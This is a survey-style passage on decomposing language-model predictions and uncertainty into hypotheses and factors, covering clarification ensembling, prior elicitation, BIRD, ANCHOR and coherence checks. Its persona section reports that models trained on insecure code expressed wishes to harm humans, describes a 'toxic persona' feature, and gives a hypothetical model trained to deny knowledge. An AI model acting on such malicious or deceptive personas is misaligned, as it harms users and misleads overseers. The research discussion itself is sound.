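In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) split a model's prediction over possible readings of a question. One of their examples is "Who is the president of this country?", which doesn't say which country. A language model writes a set of clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US". The researchers then give the answering model the question with each clarification and average its answers.

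Their aim is to separate uncertainty that comes from the question from uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. With $C$ standing for the clarification and $\oplus$ for adding it to the question, the entropy of the averaged answers splits into two parts:

$$H(Y|X) = I(Y;C|X) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[H(Y|X \oplus C)\right]$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the answers change from one clarification to another, which Hou and colleagues take as the ambiguity of the question. The other term is the average uncertainty that remains after clarification, which they treat as an estimate of what the model doesn't know. All of the uncertainty would count as ambiguity if the model gave a different answer under each clarification with complete confidence, and none of it would if the model gave the same spread of answers under every clarification.

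The design reverses deep ensembles, an older technique in which researchers train several models on the same data. Disagreement between those models indicates a lack of knowledge, because well-trained models should converge on the truth. Training many large language models costs too much, so Hou and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the input.

They tested the method on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They drew 10 answers at temperature 0.5 and grouped them by meaning. The main test was whether the ambiguity part could pick out ambiguous inputs. The scores below give the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a random ambiguous input above a random unambiguous one, so guessing would score 50.

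| Method | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | Ambiguous instructions (AmbigInst) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the direct answers | 54.9 | 66.0 |
| Asking the model how sure it is that the input is ambiguous | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| Ambiguity part, with clarifications from a language model | 71.7 | 81.3 |
| Ambiguity part, with the dataset's own clarifications | 89.8 | 96.7 |

Splitting the uncertainty helped, since total uncertainty barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. The gap between the last two rows suggests that finding the right readings is the hardest step. The ambiguities in AmbigQA are often subtle, and people notice many of them only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

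GPT-4 wrote the clarifications behind the 71.7, with 16 similar questions as examples, and the weaker gpt-3.5-turbo answered, so that score is not purely the result of self-decomposition. On the instructions, gpt-3.5-turbo did both. Hou and colleagues had made the ambiguities in that dataset very explicit, so the result doesn't show that the model could find subtle ones.

As a further check, they clarified the clarified questions again. The ambiguity part dropped sharply, as it should if the first round had settled how to read the questions. If the clarifying model had merely added random variety, the second round would presumably have produced as much disagreement as the first.

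The label "lack of knowledge" needs more caution because it assumes that the input's ambiguity is the only source of irreducible uncertainty. Hou and colleagues note this assumption and say that their usage departs from the traditional definition. If a model is asked about the next flip of a fair coin, for example, the question needs no clarification and the model may know everything relevant. Its answers should still split evenly between heads and tails, and the method would count all of that uncertainty as lack of knowledge.

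The method can also reveal ambiguity that doesn't show in a model's direct answers. Hiremath and Hiremath define "ambiguity collapse" as high entropy over the possible readings of a question with low entropy in the model's answers. A model that always took the question about the president to mean the United States would be an example. The definition needs a qualification because different readings sometimes have the same answer, in which case a confident reply is correct. Clarifying the question separates the two cases, since the answers change only if the reading matters.

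### States of the world

When the hypotheses concern the world, Bayes' rule says what the weights should be. The standard example is the number game, in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which other numbers belong to it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a Bayesian model of this game. Each hypothesis $h$ has a prior probability $P(h)$, which is its plausibility before any examples. After the examples $X$, its weight becomes

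$$P(h|X) = \frac{P(X|h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X|h')\,P(h')}$$

The prediction for a new number is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. This is the mixture formula again, with the weights computed from a prior and from how well each hypothesis explains the examples.

Suppose the examples are 2 and 8, and the concept is either the even numbers up to 100, of which there are 50, or the six powers of two from 2 to 64. If the examples are random draws from the concept, the pair has a probability of $1/50^2$ under the even numbers and $1/6^2$ under the powers of two. The pair is therefore about 69 times more likely under the narrower concept, an advantage psychologists call the size principle. Even if the even numbers had ten times the prior probability of the powers of two, the powers of two would end up with 87% of the weight. The number 16 would certainly belong to the concept because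 it fits both hypotheses, while 10 fits only the even numbers and would have a 13% chance.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) applied this scheme to concepts written in ordinary language. The method proposed 100 concepts for each set of examples. A small language model, CodeGen 350M, supplied the prior by scoring the probability of each concept's wording. Another model, Codex, translated each concept into Python code that could list the numbers belonging to the concept.

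That method calculates its weights, so it doesn't rely on a model's stated probabilities, but its purpose was to predict human judgements. The paper also measured how likely GPT-4 was to answer yes when asked directly whether a number belonged to the concept, and used this as a competing prediction of the human ratings. Such a mixture could predict human judgements well without describing how GPT-4 reached its own answers.

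Some models write out hypotheses without being asked to. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined models that play repeated games against an opponent whose policy they have to infer. In most of the reasoning they wrote before choosing a move, the models reviewed the history, formed and confirmed a hypothesis about the opponent, and calculated the expected payoff. When several policies fitted the history, they devoted more of the text to backtracking and reciting earlier rounds. The opponent's policy is a latent variable, and the paper's first results support the idea that models can store such hidden structure internally and use it to choose a move.

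### Hypotheses missing from the list

In the Bayesian calculation, a hypothesis that nobody listed has a prior of zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of evidence still gives zero. Suppose the museum is closed for renovation, but the list contains only the two schedules. No later clue can give the renovation any weight, and the model can only shift weight between two wrong explanations.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) deals with this problem in the game Twenty Questions. The model starts with up to 50 candidate animals, generated at a temperature of 1.3 to make them more varied. After each answer, the procedure keeps the candidates that fit all the answers so far and adds new ones that also fit. The paper describes adding candidates as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating, under which the set could only shrink. Strict updating would require the model to list every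 possible target and its probability at the start, which a language model cannot do.

A simpler remedy is to reserve some weight for "something else". Suppose this gets 0.1 in the museum example and the two schedules keep their proportions. Their weights fall to 0.36 and 0.54, and together they contribute 0.531 to the probability of "open". The model can't meaningfully suppose that "something else" is true, so the contribution of that hypothesis is unknown but must lie between 0 and 0.1. The probability of "open" is therefore between about 53% and 63%.

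The range is only as reliable as the reserved weight. A model that treated its list as complete would reserve almost no weight for hypotheses it had missed. The model trained by Puri and colleagues tended to treat its lists of trivia answers as complete.

### Finding a prior without asking for it

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) presents a method for recovering a model's prior by asking for many small predictions, each based on the last. The method doesn't require a list of hypotheses or stated weights. Zhu and Griffiths adapted it from experiments on people.

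In one example, Zhu and Griffiths estimated GPT-4's prior for male lifespans. Given a 20-year-old man, GPT-4 predicts that he will live to 65. A program then picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and GPT-4 predicts the lifespan of a 51-year-old man. It answers 78, so the program picks a random age between 1 and 78, and so on. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each, at temperature 1, and took the distribution of the final predictions as GPT-4's prior.

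The method works if the model behaves like a Bayesian reasoner that samples its answers. Let $h$ be the lifespan and $d$ the current age. The program draws $d$ from $p(d|h)$, and the model draws its next prediction $h'$ from $p(h'|d)$, which combines the age with the prior. If the predictions in one round already follow the prior $p(h)$, those in the next round follow

$$\sum_d p(h'|d)\sum_h p(d|h)\,p(h) = \sum_d p(h'|d)\,p(d) = p(h')$$

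so the prior reproduces itself from round to round. Chains that start elsewhere move toward it, which means that the starting age stops mattering after enough rounds. The lifespan chains settled by the second round, while those for the box-office earnings of films took 11.

The same approach could in principle recover a model's prior for museum schedules without anyone asking it how common Monday closures are. Given that a museum was open on a randomly chosen day, the model would guess how many days a week it opens. A program would then pick a random day for a museum with that schedule and report whether it was open.

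In six tests on everyday quantities, including the length of poems and the time it takes to bake a cake, the peaks of GPT-4's priors matched those from experiments on people. Zhu and Griffiths made this comparison by eye because they had only published graphs of the human data to work from. The shapes of the priors sometimes differed. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they apply modern life expectancy, and GPT-4's predictions were more realistic.

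A better test is whether the recovered prior predicts the model's other answers. Zhu and Griffiths used the recovered prior to predict a new set of GPT-4's judgements about how strongly a protein affects a gene. It had a small advantage over a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch the gene on, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual judgements, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. For proteins that suppress the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the average error was slightly larger with the recovered prior (0.27 against 0.26).

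Zhu and Griffiths also used the method on questions that GPT-4 tends to avoid answering directly. They gave it a year for one milestone, such as human-level AI, and had it predict the year of a later one. The median year was 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a Mars colony. These figures come from GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in December 2023. There is no known human prior to compare them with.

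The main assumption is that GPT-4's answers are samples from $p(h|d)$, but the experiments by Foster and by Arabi and colleagues showed how poorly models can sample. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3, with its reasoning turned off, answered 42 every time it was supposed to pick a random number from 1 to 100. If a model gave its best guess instead of a sample, the chains would concentrate on a few values even if the prior were broad. This could explain why GPT-4's estimated priors were often narrower than people's, but the priors themselves may also differ.

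The result also depends on how the program generates each new age. Zhu and Griffiths chose the method, and the proof assumes that the model interprets each age as generated that way. If GPT-4 instead implicitly assumed that people mostly ask about the lifespans of older men, the chains could settle on a distribution other than its prior.

### Authors and characters

The remaining kind of hypothesis is about who is speaking. A raw text predictor has to continue novels, forum posts and speeches, and the likely next words depend on the writer or character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn to simulate many such characters, or personas, when they first learn to predict text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how a chatbot behaves.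 The researchers say the general idea is not original to them.

They also discuss a stricter version, in which post-training works like Bayes' rule. A raw model implicitly has a distribution over hypotheses about the author of a text. Training it to give reply $y$ to prompt $x$ raises the weight of the characters who would have given that reply:

$$p_{\text{new}}(z) \propto p_{\text{old}}(z)\,p(y|x,z)$$

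Suppose a malicious programmer has 1% of the weight and writes insecure code half the time, while a competent one has 99% and writes it 0.5% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the two are about equally probable. This would help explain why models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests have also expressed a desire to harm humans. But if the training prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the example hardly changes the weights. Consistent with this, models trained with such prompts in experiments do not become broadly malicious.

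Some of the evidence comes from inside the networks, including an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o that Marks and colleagues cite. Researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active after harmful training. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The model behaved worse when the feature was strengthened and better when it was weakened. The personas therefore seem to be part of how the model works, not only labels that researchers apply to its output.

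Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they expect that the answer may change as post-training grows. At one extreme, the network could have its own goals and only play the Assistant. At the other, it could be a neutral simulator, with any goals belonging to the characters it simulates.

They do think the strict Bayesian version is too strong. One reason is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant that the Assistant would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water supply. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, although the coin flip was part of the user's message and the Assistant could not affect how it landed. Across many versions of the test, the raw model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was built from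 typically gave heads and tails about 50% each. A network that only predicted text should have done the same after post-training.

Marks and colleagues offer a theory of what the latent variable might be, but they don't ask a model to list the characters it might be simulating. Someone could turn the theory into a self-decomposition by asking for that list and then asking each character the museum question. With a modern assistant, this might explain little of the 59%, because post-training is supposed to put most of the weight on one character. A split over schedules could still explain why that character's answers vary.

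The breakdown may also identify the wrong characters. In one of the article's hypothetical examples, developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The user would see the same denial whether the model simulated a knowledgeable character who lies or switched to an honest one whose knowledge ends in 2020.

### Adding a hypothesis changes the prompt

The main objection to this approach is that the third step measures how the model answers a new prompt containing a sentence about $z$, whereas $p(y|x,z)$ in the formula is part of the original prediction. "The museum opens daily" gives the schedule, but it also suggests that the visitor has looked into the schedule and considers it important. A model might treat the sentence as a hint, or it might treat it as unreliable. The 0.95 describes the model's answer to the new prompt, and the model may never have computed anything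 like it when it answered the old one.

Hou and colleagues' results allow a partial test of this objection, although they did not run the experiment for that purpose. On a set of factual questions, they measured the entropy of the direct answers and the entropy of the pooled answers to rephrased versions of the same questions. If the rephrasing had left the model's answers alone, the two should have been similar. The pooled answers had about twice the entropy:

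| How they obtained the answers | Entropy when the model was right | Entropy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Five different sets of worked examples in the prompt | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Rephrased questions | 0.58 | 1.18 |

More than half of the increase also appeared in the middle row, where the prompts changed only the worked examples and not the question. Much of the increase may therefore come from varying the prompt in any way. Part of it may also come from pooling more replies, since a larger sample is more likely to include rare answers.

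The mismatch is even clearer for the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. The ambiguity part alone averaged 0.67, while the total entropy of the direct answers was 0.47. A part cannot be larger than the whole, so the two numbers describe different distributions, unless the sample sizes account for the difference. This doesn't undermine the method as a way to detect ambiguity, because Hou and colleagues define the prediction as the average over clarified questions. But the split doesn't necessarily describe what the model does with the original question.

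The way someone supplies the hypothesis also matters. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that example flips of a biased coin in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of its bias, so a model given the sentence "this coin favours heads" may answer differently from one given a run of heads. With flips as evidence, the models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their errors came from poor priors. For the museum, a record of several weeks' opening days might work better than a sentence stating the schedule, though it would change the prompt more.

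Work on personas provides some evidence on the other side. Marks and colleagues cite a study that found activation patterns for traits such as a tendency to flatter users. Instructions and examples in the prompt could strengthen or weaken these patterns, and so could training data. Telling a model what character to play therefore seems to act on a variable that the network already uses. But this doesn't show that the original answer was an average over several characters, or what their weights were.

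The formula is exact if the prompt asks the model to name the museum's schedule before it answers, in the same reply. The hypothesis is then text that the model has sampled, and the model answers with that text in its context. If 40% of the replies name a Monday closure and the model goes on to answer "open" in 5% of those, that branch contributes 2 percentage points to the total for "open". By the rules of probability, the contributions from all the branches add up to that total. However, the total applies only to the prompt that asks for a schedule first. If the model answers "open" in 59% of its direct replies but in 70% of the replies that name a schedule, the split explains the 70%, not the 59%.

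## Building a prediction from factors

The answer could also depend on whether the Monday is a public holiday, when some museums that normally close on Mondays open and some that open daily close. Every extra unknown multiplies the number of combinations, so measuring the model's answer under each combination soon becomes impractical. Several researchers instead have the model name the relevant unknowns, or factors, and make rough estimates about them. A separate program then combines the estimates into a prediction.

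### Two factors, four cases

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to a regular Monday closure and 0.1 to a public holiday. If the two are independent, so that knowing one doesn't change the probability of the other, the probability of each combination is a simple product. The model also estimates how likely the museum is to be open in each case:

| Schedule | Public holiday? | Probability of this case | Probability of "open" | Product |
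|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes on Mondays | Yes | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| Closes on Mondays | No | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Opens daily | Yes | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Opens daily | No | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.540 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.589 |

This is the mixture formula again, with each combination of factors as a hypothesis. The table also shows how further information would change the prediction. If the visitor learned that the Monday was a public holiday, the probability of "open" would fall to 0.42, and if they learned that the museum opens daily, it would rise to 0.95. The effect of the holiday depends on the schedule, because a holiday makes a museum that closes on Mondays more likely to be open and one that opens daily less likely.

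### How BIRD works

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, automate this kind of calculation for decisions with two possible outcomes. One of their examples is whether to build a charging station for electric vehicles at a particular location. They argue that language models are bad at precise probabilities but good at naming relevant factors, and that their rough estimates are fairly accurate when the prompt specifies every factor. The method has five steps:

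1. The model sees the general scenario but no details of the location. It writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing circumstances that would make it more likely, and summarizes them as factors with a few possible values each. It then judges which outcome each value supports. The program drops any factor that makes no difference, such as the colour of the vehicle.
2. The program picks 128 random combinations that include a value for every factor. For each combination, the model chooses one of seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the program converts the phrase to a number between 0% and 100%.
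3. The program assigns each factor value its own probability, which is how likely the outcome would be given that value alone. These probabilities start at 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the judgement in step 1. The program adjusts them until their combined predictions are as close as possible to the 128 estimates.
4. The model reads the details of the location, for example that it is on a busy highway, and decides which factor values they imply.
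5. The program averages the predictions over all the combinations that are still possible. If the details don't settle a factor, each of its values gets the same weight.

The first three steps happen once per scenario, and only the last two need repeating for each new location.

In step 3, the program combines the probabilities of the individual values $f_1$ to $f_N$ with the formula

$$P(O|f) = \frac{\prod_j P(O|f_j)}{\prod_j P(O|f_j) + \prod_j \left(1-P(O|f_j)\right)}$$

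where $O$ is the outcome. If one value alone would make it 75% likely and another 60%, the two together make it 82% likely. With $C$ for the details of the case, the average in step 5 is

$$P(O|C) = \sum_f P(O|f)\prod_j P(f_j|C)$$

Both formulas make assumptions that would cause errors in the museum example. The first formula lets a factor value push the prediction in only one direction, regardless of the other factors, so it can't represent a holiday that opens some museums and closes others. The equal weights in step 5 don't account for how common each value is. A public holiday would get a weight of 50% instead of 10%, and Monday closures would also get 50%. With those weights, the table's four estimates would average 0.455 instead of 0.589.

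### What the tests of BIRD measured

For the main test, Feng and colleagues collected 350 pairs of details that both supported the same outcome, and asked people which of the two supported it more strongly or whether they were equal. Each method gave a probability for one set of details at a time, and the researchers checked whether the two probabilities matched the order people had chosen. The scores are effectively the share of pairs on which the method agreed with people.

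| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| GPT-4 reasons, then states a probability | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 70B states a probability | 0.303 |
| GPT-4 sees both sets of details and picks the stronger | 0.540 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1 70B, starting values only | 0.568 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1 70B, fitted values | 0.588 |

BIRD did far better than stated probabilities from the same model, and slightly better than GPT-4 did when it had the advantage of seeing both sets of details. Most of the improvement came before any fitting, since the crude starting values of 75%, 50% and 25% already scored 0.568. The test checks only the order of the probabilities, so the result doesn't show that BIRD's probabilities are well calibrated. A method that made every probability 20 points too high could still get a perfect score.

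A second test measured how often each method chose the more likely outcome. With Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than step-by-step reasoning on all three datasets, and here the fitted values did clearly better than the starting values. With the older Llama 2, BIRD was better than step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and worse on two.

Both tests left out cases where BIRD could not match the details to any of its factors and returned "unknown", which made up 19% to 54% of cases depending on the model and dataset. Feng and colleagues defend the exclusion on the grounds that it doesn't depend on which answer is correct, and that a user could fall back on ordinary reasoning. Missing factors were the main weakness in the remaining cases too. When BIRD with Llama 2 gave a wrong answer that step-by-step reasoning got right, the cause was an incomplete set of factors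 in 57% of cases, a wrong match between details and factors in 30%, and the calculation in 13%.

When a prediction is built this way, users who disagree with the weight of a factor can replace its probability with their own. The program can also find the unsettled factor that matters most and ask the user about it. In 250 comparisons, people preferred BIRD's question 53% of the time and a question the model wrote directly 33% of the time.

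### More factors, and the links between them

Factors added to cover missing ones often overlap with the old ones. Suppose the museum's factors include "in a tourist district", "close to large hotels" and "popular with foreign visitors". These largely reflect the same fact, but BIRD's formula counts them as three separate pieces of evidence. If each alone would make the museum 75% likely to be open, the formula combines them to 96%.

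*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) changes the method to deal with both problems. The model writes arguments for and against an outcome over several rounds, and extracts factors from them until the list reaches a target size. A clustering program then groups similar factors, and the model gives each group a theme, such as "economic feasibility". Given the details of a specific case, the program searches for the closest themes, then for the closest factors within them. The model votes several times on which of these factors the details support, then removes any that aren't clearly relevant.

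In ANCHOR, the model outputs a probability for each factor directly, so there is no fitting step. The program combines these probabilities in two ways. One treats the factors as independent and gives the same 96% for the three tourism factors. The other has the model group factors under hidden common causes. In the museum example, the cause might be "depends on tourism", with a probability of 0.8 if the museum is open and 0.2 if it is closed. The three factors then count only as evidence about this cause, and the result is 78%. Adding more factors of the same kind could not raise it above 80%. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two results, which would be 87% with equal weights.

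Qiu and colleagues ran BIRD and ANCHOR with Qwen2.5 72B on an expanded version of the dataset from BIRD's main test, and kept the cases that BIRD could not match. BIRD's original matching covered 87.8% of the cases and scored 0.421. When the researchers forced BIRD to match each set of details to at least one factor, it covered almost all of the cases and scored 0.526. ANCHOR also covered almost all of them and scored 0.606, but it was slightly worse than BIRD at recognizing when two sets of details gave equal support.

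They then removed parts of ANCHOR to see which ones mattered. The full system scored 0.596 in this experiment:

| Change to ANCHOR (Qwen2.5 72B) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.596 |
| No hidden common causes | 0.506 |
| Fixed probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25% | 0.483 |
| Many factors, but no grouping into themes | 0.400 |

Adding factors without grouping them therefore did more harm than good. The hidden causes mattered much less in the smaller Qwen2.5 32B, where removing them lowered the score only from 0.572 to 0.558.

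On six other datasets, ANCHOR chose the correct outcome more often than any other method that used the 72B model. Its lead was clear on a dataset about the order of events (0.817 against 0.754 for BIRD). On the four fact-checking datasets, which had only 100 examples each, the lead over the next-best method was 0.021 or less, about as large as the variation between runs.

ANCHOR also used 24% of BIRD's tokens and 74% of its running time per scenario. Building its larger set of factors took more work, but the search greatly reduced the work needed for each new case. Qiu and colleagues warn that the higher coverage carries a risk, because a system that rarely returns "unknown" may instead match unfamiliar details to the wrong factors and give a confident wrong answer. They recommend human oversight and regular checks of which factors the system has matched.

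### Reconciling estimates that conflict

A model's estimates may also contradict each other. With a 40% weight on a Monday closure, the earlier split over the museum's two schedules implied a 59% chance of "open". If the model gives 70% when asked directly, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

*Let's Think Var-by-Var* (Xia, Lu and Eisner, 2024) treats such estimates as constraints and has an optimizer find the distribution that fits them best. The questions call for educated guesses, such as the price of an Airbnb with at least two beds in Newark, New Jersey. The model first lists up to four relevant variables, such as price, rating, number of beds and location, and picks pairs that affect each other. It then estimates how each variable is distributed on its own and how one variable in each pair depends on the other. It also answers the original question directly, and this answer becomes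 another constraint.

The optimizer looks for a joint distribution $p$, which gives a probability to every combination of values, by minimizing

$$-H(p) + \sum_i w_i\left(b_i - \hat{b}_i(p)\right)^2$$

Here $b_i$ is one of the model's estimates, $\hat{b}_i(p)$ is the same quantity calculated from $p$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that constraint. The entropy $H(p)$ favours distributions that are as spread out as the estimates allow. In the museum example, with equal weights and no entropy term, the best compromise puts the probability of "open" at about 65%. It also lowers the probability of a Monday closure from 40% to about 36%, so all the numbers shift a little to become consistent.

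Xia and colleagues ask for estimates about the world because these should stay the same whichever other variables are on the list, whereas a statistical model's internal parameters change whenever someone adds a variable. The method has the same difficulty as BIRD with the museum example, because all its constraints and parameters concern single variables or pairs, and a holiday effect that depends on the schedule involves three variables at once.

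The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about US time use, Airbnb listings and people's values, and compared its answers with the actual data. The scores are distances from the true distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch:

| Dataset | Direct answer, averaged over many attempts | Var-by-Var |
|---|---|---|
| American Time Use Survey | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Inside Airbnb | 0.204 | 0.203 |
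| World Values Survey | 0.166 | 0.163 |

The method was no more accurate than asking directly. Xia and colleagues suggest this was because the model could already answer the questions well without help. They expect the method to be useful only when a model can't answer the main question but can answer others that together imply the answer.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced up to two of the model's variables with random ones from the same dataset, and the accuracy did not change significantly. They had to leave out the direct answer because it often influenced the result so strongly that it would have hidden any effect of the swap. If random variables work about as well as the chosen ones, a list of variables is weak evidence of what the prediction depends on.

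### Averaging over whole models

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, gives the language model a larger role in designing the calculation. A user describes a problem in ordinary language and supplies some data. The language model writes many complete statistical models as computer programs, each with its own variables and assumptions, and standard software works out what each program predicts. The final prediction is

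$$p(z|x,t) = \sum_m p(m|x,t)\,p(z|x,m), \qquad p(m|x,t) \propto p(m|t)\,p(x|m)$$

where $t$ is the description, $x$ is the data, $m$ is one of the programs and $z$ is the quantity to predict. A program's weight depends on how likely the language model is to write it, $p(m|t)$, and on how well it explains the data, $p(x|m)$.

In one test, a user had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days and wanted to know whether it would rain the next day. Rainy days tended to follow each other, and it had rained on the last three. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 worked. Many treated the days as independent and predicted a probability near 0.36, while others used the previous day's weather and predicted about 0.67. The unweighted average was 0.573. Weighting the programs by how well they explained the data raised the average to 0.793, because one program that tracked patterns over several days received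 most of the weight.

The simple average reflects the range of assumptions that the language model tends to make. The weighted average depends heavily on the data and on whether the model happens to write a program that explains the data well. Domke notes that the method needs more samples when good programs are rare. In the hardest problem, estimating the density of gold along a rod, only about 1% of the programs worked. For problems about political polls and city temperatures, the weighted average had no obvious advantage over the simple one.

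### Rebuilding a prediction and explaining it

Anyone can trace how these systems reach their final numbers, because the calculation happens outside the language model. Raising the probability of a public holiday in the museum table from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, lowers the total from 0.589 to 0.514. But the total is a new prediction. The model didn't use the table when it gave its original replies, 59% of which were yes. The match between 0.589 and 59% doesn't show that the model weighed the schedule against the holiday, or that the possibility of a holiday affected its replies at all.

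The systems' successes count against reading them as explanations, because a system that improves on a model's prediction can't also describe that prediction accurately. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people on 30% of the pairs when it stated probabilities directly and on 59% when it was part of BIRD, so the two methods must have ranked at least 28% of the pairs differently.

Even when the answers agree, the reasoning behind them may differ. Feng and colleagues mention that step-by-step reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer for poor reasons. In one example, the prompt described a hot sauce made with a large amount of habanero peppers. Llama 2 correctly concluded that it would be hotter than a jalapeño sauce, but its written reasoning included only the fact that habaneros are generally hotter, not the amount used. BIRD's factors would have included the amount. Qiu and colleagues also found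 that ANCHOR's performance depended little on which language model supplied the probabilities, as long as the model could roughly distinguish strong evidence from weak. This makes the system more robust, but it also means that the final number depends little on any one model's way of answering.

BIRD is easier to defend as an explanation of the 128 rough estimates, because the program fits its probabilities to them. To support that reading, someone would have to test the fitted probabilities on combinations the program had not used. Researchers who explain other kinds of model already apply this standard. Mayne and colleagues point to LIME and SHAP, two methods that approximate a complex model with a simple one and judge the simple one by how well it predicts the complex one's behaviour near a given input. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026)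 describes a test of this kind, in which a language model queried 32 clinical prediction models and wrote a readable formula approximating each. On test inputs, the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the clinical models' outputs on average, though the typical formula had 128 terms, which is a lot to read. The 32 models were conventional clinical models, so the result doesn't show how well a language model can describe itself.

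Matching outputs would still be weak evidence. Changing one factor in the prompt would be more informative. According to the museum table, the share of yes replies should fall to about 42% if the visitor mentions that the Monday is a public holiday, and rise to about 95% if the visitor mentions that the museum opens daily. Someone could check this by sampling replies to the changed prompts, although the added sentence might also influence the model in other ways. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines a suitable measure, the average change in a model's answer distribution when a concept in the question takes a different value, but compares it with the model's stated reasons, not with a factor calculation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same principle to interpretability methods in general, treating each as a simplified stand-in for the model, with a measure of how far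 its answers to specified questions differ from the model's.

The main experiments in the papers on BIRD, ANCHOR, Var-by-Var and Large Language Bayes compare the rebuilt predictions with human judgements, correct answers or real data, and include no such test. The closest evidence comes from Xia and colleagues, who found that the extra constraints barely changed the model's direct answers. But the direct answer was one of the constraints, so some agreement was inevitable.

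Another kind of test applies when the model writes out the factors and then makes the prediction itself. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the model first writes an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and then a decision. The researchers edit the structure so that it implies a different decision, leave the question unchanged, and check whether the model's decision changes to match. In BIRD, a program calculates the result, so editing a factor changes it automatically and the test would reveal nothing about the language model. If the model made the decision itself, the test could show whether it used the factors it had written, but not whether those factors had influenced the answer it gave before anyone asked for them.

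## Whether the parts add up to the whole

Changing a factor and sampling the model's replies again takes many queries. A test that needs fewer queries is to check whether the numbers in a breakdown are consistent with each other and with the model's direct answer. A set of probabilities is coherent if it satisfies the rules of probability. Checking coherence doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so the test works even for events that are years away.

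### Four checks on a breakdown

In the split over two schedules, a museum that closes on Mondays had a weight of 0.4 and a 5% chance of being open, and one that opens daily had a weight of 0.6 and a 95% chance. A coherent breakdown passes four checks:

- The weights sum to one, as 0.4 and 0.6 do.
- The weighted parts equal the direct answer. The parts add up to 0.59, so the model should also give 0.59 when someone only asks how likely the museum is to be open. This rule is the law of total probability.
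- Updating follows Bayes' rule. The Monday-closure schedule contributes 0.02 of the 0.59. If the visitor finds the museum open, the weight on that schedule should therefore fall from 0.4 to 0.02/0.59, or about 0.03.
- Rewording changes nothing. "How likely is it that the museum will be open?" and "Estimate the probability that the museum will be open" should get the same number.

A fair test compares probabilities that are either all stated or all measured. It also uses a new conversation for each query, because a model with its earlier numbers in context could adjust the next one to fit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* collects forecasts both in separate conversations and within a single chat, and treats agreement within a single chat as the weaker test.

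### A gap of 0.16

Suppose the model gives all the numbers in the museum split, and they combine to a 0.59 probability that the museum is open. When someone asks for that probability directly in a new conversation, the model outputs 0.75, which is 0.16 higher.

Some of the mismatch between the direct answer and the one computed from the parts could be chance, since every stated number is a sample. The first step is to repeat each query in several wordings. If the direct answers range from 0.5 to 0.8, that variation may account for most of the mismatch.

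If the gap persists, the weights may be wrong. Lowering the weight on a Monday closure from 0.4 to 0.22 would bring the total to 0.75. The chances of being open under each schedule are a less likely cause. Making a museum that opens daily certain to be open would raise the total only to 0.62. Changing only the chance for a museum that closes on Mondays would mean raising it to 45% to reach 0.75. Someone could test the weights by asking the model how many of 100 such museums close on Mondays. Answers near 22 would suggest that the original weights were wrong.

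The list may also be missing a hypothesis. The prompt mentions school holidays, and some museums that normally close on Mondays might open during them. If these museums accounted for 0.18 of the 0.4 and had a 95% chance of being open, the total would again be 0.75. Asking the model how likely it is that neither schedule applies could reveal the missing hypothesis.

The direct answer may also come from a different process, such as one that associates tourist districts with long opening hours and does not use schedules. To test this, someone could add to the prompt that 60% of the city's museums close on Mondays. With that weight, the parts would give 0.41. If the direct answer stayed at 0.75, it probably would not depend on the schedule. If it fell by about as much as the total from the parts, the schedule would seem to matter, even though the two totals would still disagree.

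### Seven current models

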